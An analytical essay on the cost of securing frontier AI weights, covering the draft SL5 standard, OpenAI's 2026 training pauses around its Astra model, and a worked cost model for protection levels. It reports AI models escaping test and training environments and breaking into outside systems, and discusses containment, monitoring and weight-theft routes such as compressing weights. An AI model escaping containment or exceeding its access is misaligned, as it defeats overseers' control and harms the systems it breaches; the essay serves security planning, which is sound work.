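A developer can properly secure its stored weights from the first day of a run only if it has paid for that security beforehand. The draft SL5 standard describes what a company would have to build, and how its researchers would have to work, for the highest level of protection. OpenAI's experience with its Astra model in 2026 gives some idea of the cost of tightening security during training.

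### Training a model under SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft, published in March 2026, mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Such models may be worth more to the company for internal use than for sale. Under the draft, the company develops, trains and uses them on a network with no connection to the outside world. That network contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that works on them directly. Each enclave must fit in a single facility.

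The draft gives no estimate of what its rules would cost or how much they would slow research. Invented figures can at least show where the time would go.

Without an outside connection, researchers can't download a software package when they need one, and an agent in training can't search the live web, so the company has to bring in copies of whatever they use. Each outside file first goes to a separate staging area, where software scans it for material designed to corrupt a model. People then review what the software flags, or a sample of it. If a training set has 20 billion documents and the software flags one in a million, a reviewer who spends a minute on each flagged document needs about eight working weeks. If it flags one in ten thousand, the review takes about 16 years. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect corrupting material prepared by a skilled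 attacker.

The rule on code would probably frustrate researchers most. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may program interactively there. Researchers often try a change, look at the result and try another. If approval takes four hours, a researcher who makes ten changes one after another waits 40 hours, a full working week, for what might otherwise take an afternoon. One who can plan all ten in advance could submit them together and wait once.

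Emergencies are more expensive. Suppose the hypothetical run with $200 million of computing is due to last 100 days. Each hour that a fault idles the machines wastes about $83,000, so a four-hour wait for a signed repair costs about $333,000. The developer would want a faster route for urgent repairs, but an attacker would look for that route first.

The draft reduces the burden by keeping most other work outside the enclaves. On the wider SL5 network, researchers and AI models can run code that nobody has fully reviewed if it runs in a confined environment. They can also send requests to the protected model through an interface and try ideas on less capable models. But fine-tuning a model and studying its internal workings require the weights, so the slower rules would also apply to some safety research.

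### A limit on outgoing data

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, so even if every alarm fails, a thief can't copy the weights faster than that limit. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the exact limit, because it depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects.

A company might want stealing the invented one-trillion-parameter model's 2 terabytes of weights to take at least a year. It would then have to limit outgoing data to about 63 kilobytes a second, enough for roughly 16,000 tokens of plain text. If 1,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce 50,000 tokens a second, about three times the limit. The draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning before the output leaves the enclave. If four fifths of the output were reasoning, the remaining 10,000 tokens a second would fit within the limit.

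However, a thief could also shrink the weights by rounding each parameter from two bytes to half a byte. The same model would then take up 0.5 terabytes, and the thief could copy it out in about three months. To keep the delay at a year, the company would have to lower the limit to about 16 kilobytes a second, which would be too low for the agents' output unless the company compressed that too. The limit works best for a large model with short answers. The draft calls for other controls if a model isn't much larger than the output that has to leave.

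The limit causes the most trouble for training across several sites. In ordinary training, all the machines combine their corrections to the weights at every step, possibly thousands of times a day. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of corrections for the invented model is another 2 terabytes, which would take a year to send. The draft requires staff to carry anything too large for the limit on encrypted physical media. It speculates that several sites could do reinforcement learning by exchanging corrections this way once a day, but warns that training across sites may not be feasible.

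A company with enough chips and electricity at one site would lose little from this restriction. A company that planned to spread its largest run over three data centers might have to build a bigger data center or train a smaller model. The draft lists this among its main open questions and invites evidence on whether long-distance connections could be made safe against states. If they could, the most expensive restriction in the draft might become unnecessary.

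### What a company has to start years ahead

A company has to prepare some security measures years before it needs them, while other costs begin only when it puts a model under SL5.

| Part of the defense | When the preparation has to start | What it costs once in use |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Before construction, because the shielding is part of the walls, floor and power supply | Guards, escorts and slower repairs |
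| Chips | While the manufacturer is still designing them | Checks that each chip runs only signed code |
| Staff | Before the company fills the most sensitive jobs | Monitoring, and new background checks every 13 to 18 months |
| Code approval | Before activation, so that the tools and testers are ready | Waits for testing and signing |
| Limits on outgoing data | When the company plans which systems go inside the enclave | Less output, and perhaps no training across sites |

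The buildings resemble the rooms in which US intelligence agencies handle secrets. They have no windows if safety codes permit, no wireless devices, and shielding to stop anyone from reading the equipment's signals. Interlocking doors stop people from following others in. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present. Keeping two people there around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, so each site would need at least nine people with that clearance, before allowing for holidays and illness.

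The chips may be the hardest part to speed up. They have to keep the weights secret even from the computer that hosts them, and resist attacks on the hardware itself. Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in current products. For example, some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor. Manufacturers need years to add security features, and customers have to request them before the design is final. A company could avoid the wait by running only bundles of operations that it has checked for leaks, but this may complicate its software.

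Vetting also takes preparation. Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. People in the most sensitive jobs are also interviewed and accept limits on what they may do after leaving. According to the paper, private vetting probably isn't enough against a major state, and companies may need government help. The paper leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard, which is a serious problem for companies that hire researchers worldwide.

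The task force behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Companies would pay for the slow preparations early but accept the daily restrictions only when needed. A company that never trained a model dangerous enough to need SL5 would have paid for buildings and chips it didn't fully use, but its researchers wouldn't have spent years waiting for code approval.

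Six months is still longer than many training runs. Suppose a 100-day run produces a model on day 51 that needs SL5. Taking six months as 180 days, the company has to decide to activate SL5 129 days before training starts, based on a forecast. If it waits until the first day of the run, SL5 will be ready 80 days after the run ends.

Moving a run into an enclave halfway through would be awkward too. Someone could carry a 14-terabyte checkpoint inside on an encrypted disk in an afternoon, but the enclave would also need enough chips to continue the run, and the copies left outside would have only their old protection. The draft applies its strictest rules to models that pass capability thresholds chosen by the company, so an early checkpoint could stay out of the enclave. But a company that expects the finished model to need SL5 would do better to start training inside.

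### Astra from July to September

OpenAI's experience shows some of the disruption that security measures can cause in practice, though its measures fell far short of SL5. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face. Right afterward, OpenAI barred its frontier models from any job in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

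On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability, the highest threshold in its framework, for Astra, an unreleased model that wasn't involved in the incident. OpenAI was strengthening encryption and other protection for the weights, isolating the environments where it tested the model, and restricting the model's tools and network access. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

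By August 18, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold. The company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the pause had evidently stopped some of that research too. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon but said the pause would affect later releases, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

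OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, at least ten days after reporting it on hold. In its September 1 post, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. In tests by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

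Astra was on the market as GPT-6 Astra by September 11, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). That was at most five weeks after OpenAI first suspected that the model was Critical.

### A second pause

The new controls soon failed. On September 20, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. This time it also stopped evaluating them and running them with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The company decided to start a new run instead of resuming training of the model that escaped. It lost the computing that model had used after the point from which the new run began, and it hasn't published how much that was.

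On September 28, during this pause, OpenAI published its call to require safety documentation before training continues. If such a rule had applied in July, OpenAI would have had to show that its research environment was ready before the work went ahead, instead of stopping the work and rebuilding the environment afterward.

The second pause lasted about four weeks. On October 23, OpenAI reported that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Frontier models now trained without internet access. The company had also had its strongest models attack the new barriers before relying on them, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

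OpenAI also now requires more before staff can use a model widely. Astra had to go through a new alignment test before broader internal deployment.

### Guarding the weights and containing the model

Most of the costs that OpenAI reported came from keeping running models under control, rather than from protecting stored weights against thieves.

| Measure | Protects stored weights from thieves | Contains a running model | Cost that OpenAI reported |
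|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and other weight protection | Yes | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself | No separate figure |
| Sealed environments for risky jobs | Slightly | Yes | Jobs paused until OpenAI had moved them |
| Limits on network access | Closes some routes out | Yes | Part of the delays |
| Fewer shared services and standing privileges | Yes | Yes | No separate figure |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | No | Yes | About 20% of the computing it monitors |
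| More evidence of alignment before the largest run | No | Yes | The run stayed on hold until August 28 |

OpenAI wrote that the new standards had required substantial engineering and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure and didn't separate the work on weight protection from the rest. Encrypting stored files may have been a small part of the total. Limiting access to them would have been more work, because many of the jobs that OpenAI had to move also load the weights.

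The 20% figure is a share of the computing that the monitored models use when they run, and doesn't apply to pre-training. If the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning used $30 million of computing in the invented $200 million run, monitoring them would add $6 million, or 3% of the run's total cost. OpenAI warns that the cost varies a lot between jobs.

The cost continues after training, since OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever its staff use the model with tools. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers, eWeek reports. But the monitors use the same limited computing capacity as Astra, and Siddiqui notes that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much of it.

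A developer would have to pay for this monitoring however early it set it up, so the 20% isn't a cost of acting late. The pauses are more likely to be one, because a company with a finished research environment wouldn't have needed to stop work to build it. At $2 million of computing a day, a two-week halt to the invented run would cost at most $28 million, and the four-week pause about twice that. The loss would be smaller if the machines did other work in the meantime, and OpenAI did continue with smaller training runs during the summer.

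The rival's gain is harder to estimate. OpenAI has said that its pause in training and evaluation hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. Investors were already disappointed in August. Yicai relays reports that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. A company in that position has a strong reason to postpone security work that might slow it down, but it also has a reason to avoid a sudden stop of unknown length, which is harder to plan around than a fixed monthly cost.

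### How much of the cost came from being late

OpenAI had to retrofit its research environment while people were using it. Staff examined jobs individually, rebuilt some of them and left others paused for weeks. Every new project that relies on an insecure shared service adds another job to move later, so this work probably grows the longer a company puts it off. An early start would also have let researchers continue on the old systems while engineers built and tested the new ones.

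The two-week pause should not, though, be attributed to OpenAI's late discovery that Astra was dangerous. If the pause was over by August 18, it began no later than August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6. OpenAI says the pause came after the Hugging Face incident, but in August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. The test result for Astra led to further restrictions and more paused work, but nobody outside the company can tell how many days of delay each cause added.

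Outsiders can't fully verify the reason for the pause either. Some commentators quoted by Yicai suspected that it was marketing, or an excuse that other developers might copy when a training run went badly. OpenAI's later conduct makes this less likely. It published the failure in September, stopped a wider range of work and abandoned a model, which would be a drastic way to hide a disappointing result.

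The larger problem is that there was no second Astra, trained by the same company with strong security from the first day. Such a run might have finished sooner because it had no pause, or later because the controls would have slowed every experiment for months. Anthropic offers only a weak comparison. It told reporters that its guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Axios had reported a day earlier that Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests. Early security can cause delays too. Anthropic has said that it delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security, but not for how long.

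Early controls that added less than 14 days to a 100-day training run would delay it less than one two-week pause, but they would slow every run, including those that would never have needed a pause. If only one run in three would otherwise need a two-week pause, waiting would add an average of just under five days per run, and early controls would save time only if they added less than that. If a late start instead led to six weeks of pauses, the combined length of OpenAI's two, the average would rise to 14 days. A company could measure how much a given control slows work by trying it on a small team. The chance that a future run will need a pause is much harder to estimate, and two pauses at one company are too few to base an estimate on.

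September's failure complicates the case for acting early. OpenAI had spent weeks on its defenses when it restarted its largest run on August 28, and a model still got out 23 days later. Building the same defenses a year earlier might have left the same gap. Some weaknesses may show up only when a very capable model tries to get through, and OpenAI could use such models to attack its barriers in October because it had already trained them. Still, early containment would have given the company time for several rounds of these tests with weaker models, before a failure could do serious harm.

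Protection against theft depends less on this kind of discovery. A company can set up encryption for its checkpoints, a record of every copy and limits on who can decrypt them before it trains anything, without waiting for a model capable enough to test these controls. Adding them late also does the most lasting damage, because a developer can't recover a stolen copy the way it can restart a paused job.

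None of OpenAI's posts about Astra reports a theft of its weights. If nobody stole them, OpenAI lost little by protecting them late, beyond the work it had to do anyway. If somebody did, the loss could far exceed everything in the table, and OpenAI might not know. The few weeks' delay is only the visible effect of late security, so a developer that counted nothing else would leave out the risk that the security was supposed to reduce.

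## A worked example of setting protection levels through a run

To weigh the risk of theft against the cost of preventing it, a developer has to estimate what a thief could do with each copy of a model. As an example, suppose the hypothetical run with one trillion parameters and $200 million of computing has 80 days of pre-training, 20 days of later training and 20 days of final tests before release. Suppose also that it uses four times as much computing as the best model anyone can download.

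The other details are invented too. The developer normally operates at SL3, roughly where *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on unreleased models, places frontier companies. It forecasts that the finished model could carry out long cyberattacks with little help and would know a good deal about dangerous biology. Leading state agencies would want such a model, so it needs SL4. Installing the missing controls takes 90 days.

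### Six copies and four questions

The developer asks four questions about each copy, in this order:

1. Is it weaker than the best downloadable model at every dangerous ability, after both have had the same further training? If so, ordinary security is enough for the file itself.
2. If not, what could a thief make of it, and with how much money and skill? The level has to stop the attackers who could use the result.
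3. Who can reach it? Wide access calls for controls on requests and fewer copies of the file, but never for a lower level.
4. What will the next stage of training add? If the next copy needs a higher level, the place where the developer stores it must reach that level first.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a similar check for models in internal use, but would give extra security to those riskier than the company's best released model. For theft, the best downloadable model is a better comparison, because companies usually keep the weights of their released models secret too.

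| Copy | Weaker than the best download? | What a thief could make of it | Who can reach it | Forecast for the next stage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of pre-training | Yes | Nothing better than a free model, without a lot more training | Training engineers, test jobs | Overtakes the best download within a week | SL3, with SL4 from day 21 |
| 80% of pre-training | No | A strong model, for $8 million to $27 million | The same | Better mathematics and code | SL4 |
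| Base model | No | A near-equal of the finished model, for up to $27 million | Post-training teams as well | Much better at long tasks | SL4 |
| Helpful-only model | No | Ready to use | Testers, automated graders | None; delete after testing | SL4, with strict control of requests |
| Release candidate | No | Ready after about a day's work | Product teams, outside testers, cloud providers | Release | SL4 |
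| Old checkpoint, previous generation | On average, but not in biology | A model with one dangerous strength | Archive staff | Better public training methods may improve it | Delete, or SL4 offline |

The developer saves the 20% checkpoint on day 16. The run overtakes the best downloadable model on day 22, after about 28% of its data, according to the formula for training loss. The day 16 checkpoint won't get stronger by itself, but within a week the same storage system will hold later checkpoints that need SL4. To have SL4 ready for day 21, the developer must start installing it about 70 days before the run begins. A more cautious developer would have it running from the first day of the run, in case someone breaks in early and waits for a stronger checkpoint.

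The case for SL4 is stronger at the 80% checkpoint, because the forecast includes biology and the model already has most of the biology knowledge, though this choice is also open to reasonable disagreement. The argument for SL3 is that the skill needed for long cyberattacks comes mostly from later training, which a criminal group with $1 million couldn't pay for, although a state could. If hacking were the only danger, SL3 might be defensible until post-training began, provided the controls for SL4 were ready.

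The base model's protection level is less open to dispute. The helpful-only model needs no higher level than the release candidate, because refusals are so easy to remove. The release candidate is harder to protect in practice because cloud providers may need a copy before launch. If a provider's systems reach only SL3, that copy is protected only to SL3, even if the developer's own systems reach a higher level.

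If the developer judged the old checkpoint by its average score, it would get only ordinary security, which is why the first question is about every dangerous ability. Nobody uses the file, so the developer loses little by deleting it or keeping it offline.

### Three policies for the whole run

The developer can now compare the costs of using SL4 from the first day, from a forecast trigger point on day 21, or only by release. If it divides the 120 days into six equal periods, the expected loss is:

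L = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + p₆h₆ + C

Here p is the chance of a theft during a period, h is the harm from what the thief takes, and C is the cost of the extra security. h includes only damage beyond what people could already do with free models.

Suppose the chance of theft in each 20-day period is 1% at SL3 and 0.2% at SL4. Theft of the finished model would cause $10 billion of harm on average, for instance through a one-in-fifty chance of $500 billion in damage. Working under SL4 costs $10 million per period in slower research and idle machines. These figures are invented, and they exclude the cost of building the SL4 controls because every policy needs those controls by release.

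| Days | Strongest copy by the end | Harm if stolen | Expected harm at SL3 | Expected harm at SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 25% of pre-training | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 21–40 | 50% of pre-training | $2 billion | $20 million | $4 million |
| 41–60 | 75% of pre-training | $4 billion | $40 million | $8 million |
| 61–80 | Base model | $6 billion | $60 million | $12 million |
| 81–100 | Nearly finished model | $8 billion | $80 million | $16 million |
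| 101–120 | Release candidate | $10 billion | $100 million | $20 million |
| Whole run | | | $300 million | $60 million |

The totals for the three policies follow from the table:

| When SL4 starts | Expected harm | Cost of working under SL4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | $60 million | $60 million | $120 million |
| Forecast trigger, day 21 | $60 million | $50 million | $110 million |
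| Release | $300 million | $0 | $300 million |

Waiting until release is by far the most expensive policy, and the other two are close in cost. SL4 lowers the chance of theft by 0.8 percentage points per period, so it is worth its $10 million cost when the harm from a theft exceeds $1.25 billion. The harm exceeds that amount in every period except the first.

A forecast that is wrong by a few weeks can cancel out the savings from waiting for the trigger. If the developer is 20 days late in starting SL4, the total rises to $116 million, still slightly below the cost of starting on the first day. If it is 40 days late, the total is $138 million.

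A developer that forecasts late can't make up the time by rushing, because some security measures take too long to put in place. RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before investing in the next. But if a company needs to climb several levels within a few years, RAND suggests identifying the slow measures from the higher levels and starting them in parallel.

### What would change the answer

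The cost of security matters less than one might expect. In this example, SL4 from the first day would still match the cost of waiting if it cost $40 million per period, which is the price of all the run's computing for 20 days. (A slower run could also cost the developer its lead over rivals, which this figure leaves out.)

The size of the harm matters much more. If every harm in the table were a tenth as large, no period would reach the break-even point. Waiting until release would cost $30 million, compared with $56 million for the trigger policy and $66 million for SL4 from the first day.

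This may explain some of the disagreement between companies and their critics. If the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion in lost business and cause $9 billion in damage to other people, a developer that counts only its own loss would conclude that it should wait, but it would start early if it had to count everyone's losses. Both calculations are correct, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer.

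The answer also depends on how much SL4 helps. If it lowers the chance of theft only from 1% to 0.9%, waiting would cost $300 million, compared with $320 million for the trigger policy and $330 million for starting on the first day. RAND found that eight of 38 attack methods are probably beyond the attackers SL3 should stop but feasible for more capable ones. That suggests SL4 measures can make a real difference against states, although the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how much.

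An economic result from Gordon and Loeb (2002), described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), gives a rough check on such budgets. Under broad assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a breach, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss it protects against, and is often much smaller. Here the expected loss without SL4 is $300 million, so the limit is about $111 million, and the $50 million or $60 million for SL4 is within it. With a tenth of the harm, the limit falls to about $11 million, and both budgets exceed it. The result is less useful for choosing between levels, because a developer usually has to buy a level's measures as a package rather than increase spending gradually.

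The chances of theft are still a guess, even after this arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. The Meta and Mistral leaks provide little evidence of how often spies succeed, because they followed from sharing the weights with outsiders.

An alternative is to estimate the chance of theft from a definition of security. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario about the future of AI, counts a company as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If one such attempt followed another without a break, the chance of theft would be about 1.7% in each 20-day period. That is more than eight times the invented figure for SL4, and it would raise expected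 harm under SL4 over the run from $60 million to about $510 million. A developer should therefore try a wide range of chances and see whether the ranking of the policies changes, without putting much trust in any of the totals.

Averages also don't reflect that theft can't be undone, whereas starting SL4 20 days too early costs only $10 million. In the formula, a one-in-fifty chance of a $500 billion disaster is equal to a certain loss of $10 billion. Most people would pay more than $10 billion to avoid that risk, which is a reason to start earlier than the break-even point.

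### An intruder who waits

The formula's most serious mistake is to assume that the chance of theft in each period depends only on the security in that period. Someone who breaks in during the first 20 days, when the checkpoints are worthless, has no reason to risk discovery by taking one. They can instead create a hidden account, learn how the company moves its files, and come back for the finished model.

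Such patience appears realistic, since RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Attackers also often enter through something unimportant. The hackers who attacked the Sands casino company broke into a poorly protected test server, found a senior engineer's password there and used it to reach the rest of the network. Attackers could use a store of weak checkpoints in the same way.

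The developer can add this risk to the comparison. Suppose the chance that an intruder gets in during the first 20 days is again 1% under SL3 and 0.2% under SL4, and that some of these intruders stay hidden until they can steal the finished model. If all of them did, using SL3 for those 20 days would add $80 million of expected harm compared with SL4. The trigger policy saves only $10 million over the same 20 days, so using SL4 from the first day is better if more than one in eight intruders stays hidden.

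An upgrade to new machines, new passwords and freshly installed software would remove many intruders, even undetected ones, but adding stronger protections to the old system might remove none. A developer that wants to save money in the early weeks should therefore move the run on day 21 to a clean, separate system where no old passwords work. But that requires a second set of machines or a pause to rebuild the first set, and either could easily cost more than the $10 million saved.

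An intruder could also have entered the company long before the run began. In that case, switching on SL4 on the first day is no better than doing so on day 21 unless the developer starts with a clean system. This is a reason to prepare earlier rather than to delay SL4.

### One level or several

Four of the six copies need SL4 for the same reason, and the early checkpoint shares their storage. A developer might therefore give every checkpoint the same level. Staff would not have to judge each file, and a bad test or an old label could not cause a file to be stored in the wrong place.

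Even a low error rate in sorting is dangerous, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose a run leaves 1,000 copies, of which 100 are dangerous, and each dangerous copy has an independent 1% chance of wrongly getting a low protection level. The chance that at least one dangerous copy is in the less secure store is then 63%. Protecting every copy equally would avoid sorting mistakes, but it would miss forgotten copies, so the company would still have to search for them.

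The main reasons to use several levels are cost and convenience. Strict rules slow down work on harmless files, and people who find the rules pointless may look for ways around them. A single level could also weaken security. If 300 people need weak checkpoints for routine tests and the developer clears them all for its most secure system, any of them could use that access to steal a more capable one. The developer can reduce this risk by protecting all files at the same level but setting permissions separately for each file.

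The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives a detailed example of grading. A company would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to critical infrastructure and to "covered models", the models the company has decided need SL5. People at the lowest two levels sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. At SenL-3, they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they tell the company about their travel and acknowledge that some operations need two people's approval. SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights, at least one of whom must take part in any two-person operation on the weights.

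These levels apply to people, not checkpoints, although descriptions of the scheme differ. In an online discussion with jesse__, luiscosio, who helped develop the scheme, presented it as a way to label assets such as weights, training data and test sets. Each label would determine who can use the asset, where it can run, and what the company must record. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* sorts staff by the access they hold, as the draft does. A company would need to label both staff and assets, since it can't tell how sensitive a person's access is until it knows how dangerous the files are.

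A training run could make the labels for people outdated within days. The draft calls for a review of each position every year and whenever its duties or access requirements change significantly. On day 22 of the invented run, an engineer's job is the same as on day 21, but the checkpoints in that engineer's care have become more dangerous than any free model. A new background check can't be completed in a day. The company should therefore set each person's level before the run, based on what the finished model will probably need.

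In the same discussion, jesse__ doubted that locking up weights could work at all, because attackers can always study a model by sending it requests. That concern is fair for a product with millions of users, but it applies much less to an unreleased checkpoint, which outsiders normally can't query. Stealing the weights would also give a thief far more than a set of answers.

For the invented run, one level for everything in the live training system is the better choice. Sorting would save $10 million at most, and an early intruder or a late forecast could easily cost more. Grading makes sense for files that leave this system, such as a weak checkpoint that a team wants for a long research project. Those files should start at the high level, and the developer should lower their protection only after testing them. If they started at the low level, a file that nobody tested would stay there.

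### Signs that a scheme is failing

A scheme can look orderly on paper while dangerous copies sit in the wrong places. An auditor, or a manager inside the company, could look for these signs:

- A search of the company's machines finds copies that are missing from the register. Even one matters, because it means that nobody chose a level for that file.
- Labels stay the same after the run passes a trigger point. A checkpoint from day 60 should not have inherited its level from day 16.
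- The company lists models only by family name. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic appears to group internal versions of Claude Opus 4.6 under that one name, even when they differ from the public version. That may be enough for a public report, but a security team needs a separate entry for each version.
- Some versions never get tested. The same essay warns that this can happen to versions made for small research projects, including ones that a team has deliberately trained to misbehave or to be better at something dangerous.
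- Almost every change is downward. If the company often lowers levels and never raises one during a run, its staff are probably using the scheme to get around inconvenient rules.
- Temporary access doesn't end. The number of people who can reach the weights keeps growing, although the number who need them doesn't.
- Test results repeatedly exceed the forecasts. One surprise is normal, but three in a row mean that the trigger points are too late.
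- Hired attackers get from the less secure store to the more secure one. The two stores then have the same level in practice, and it is the lower one.
- The date for stronger security moves back while training continues on schedule.
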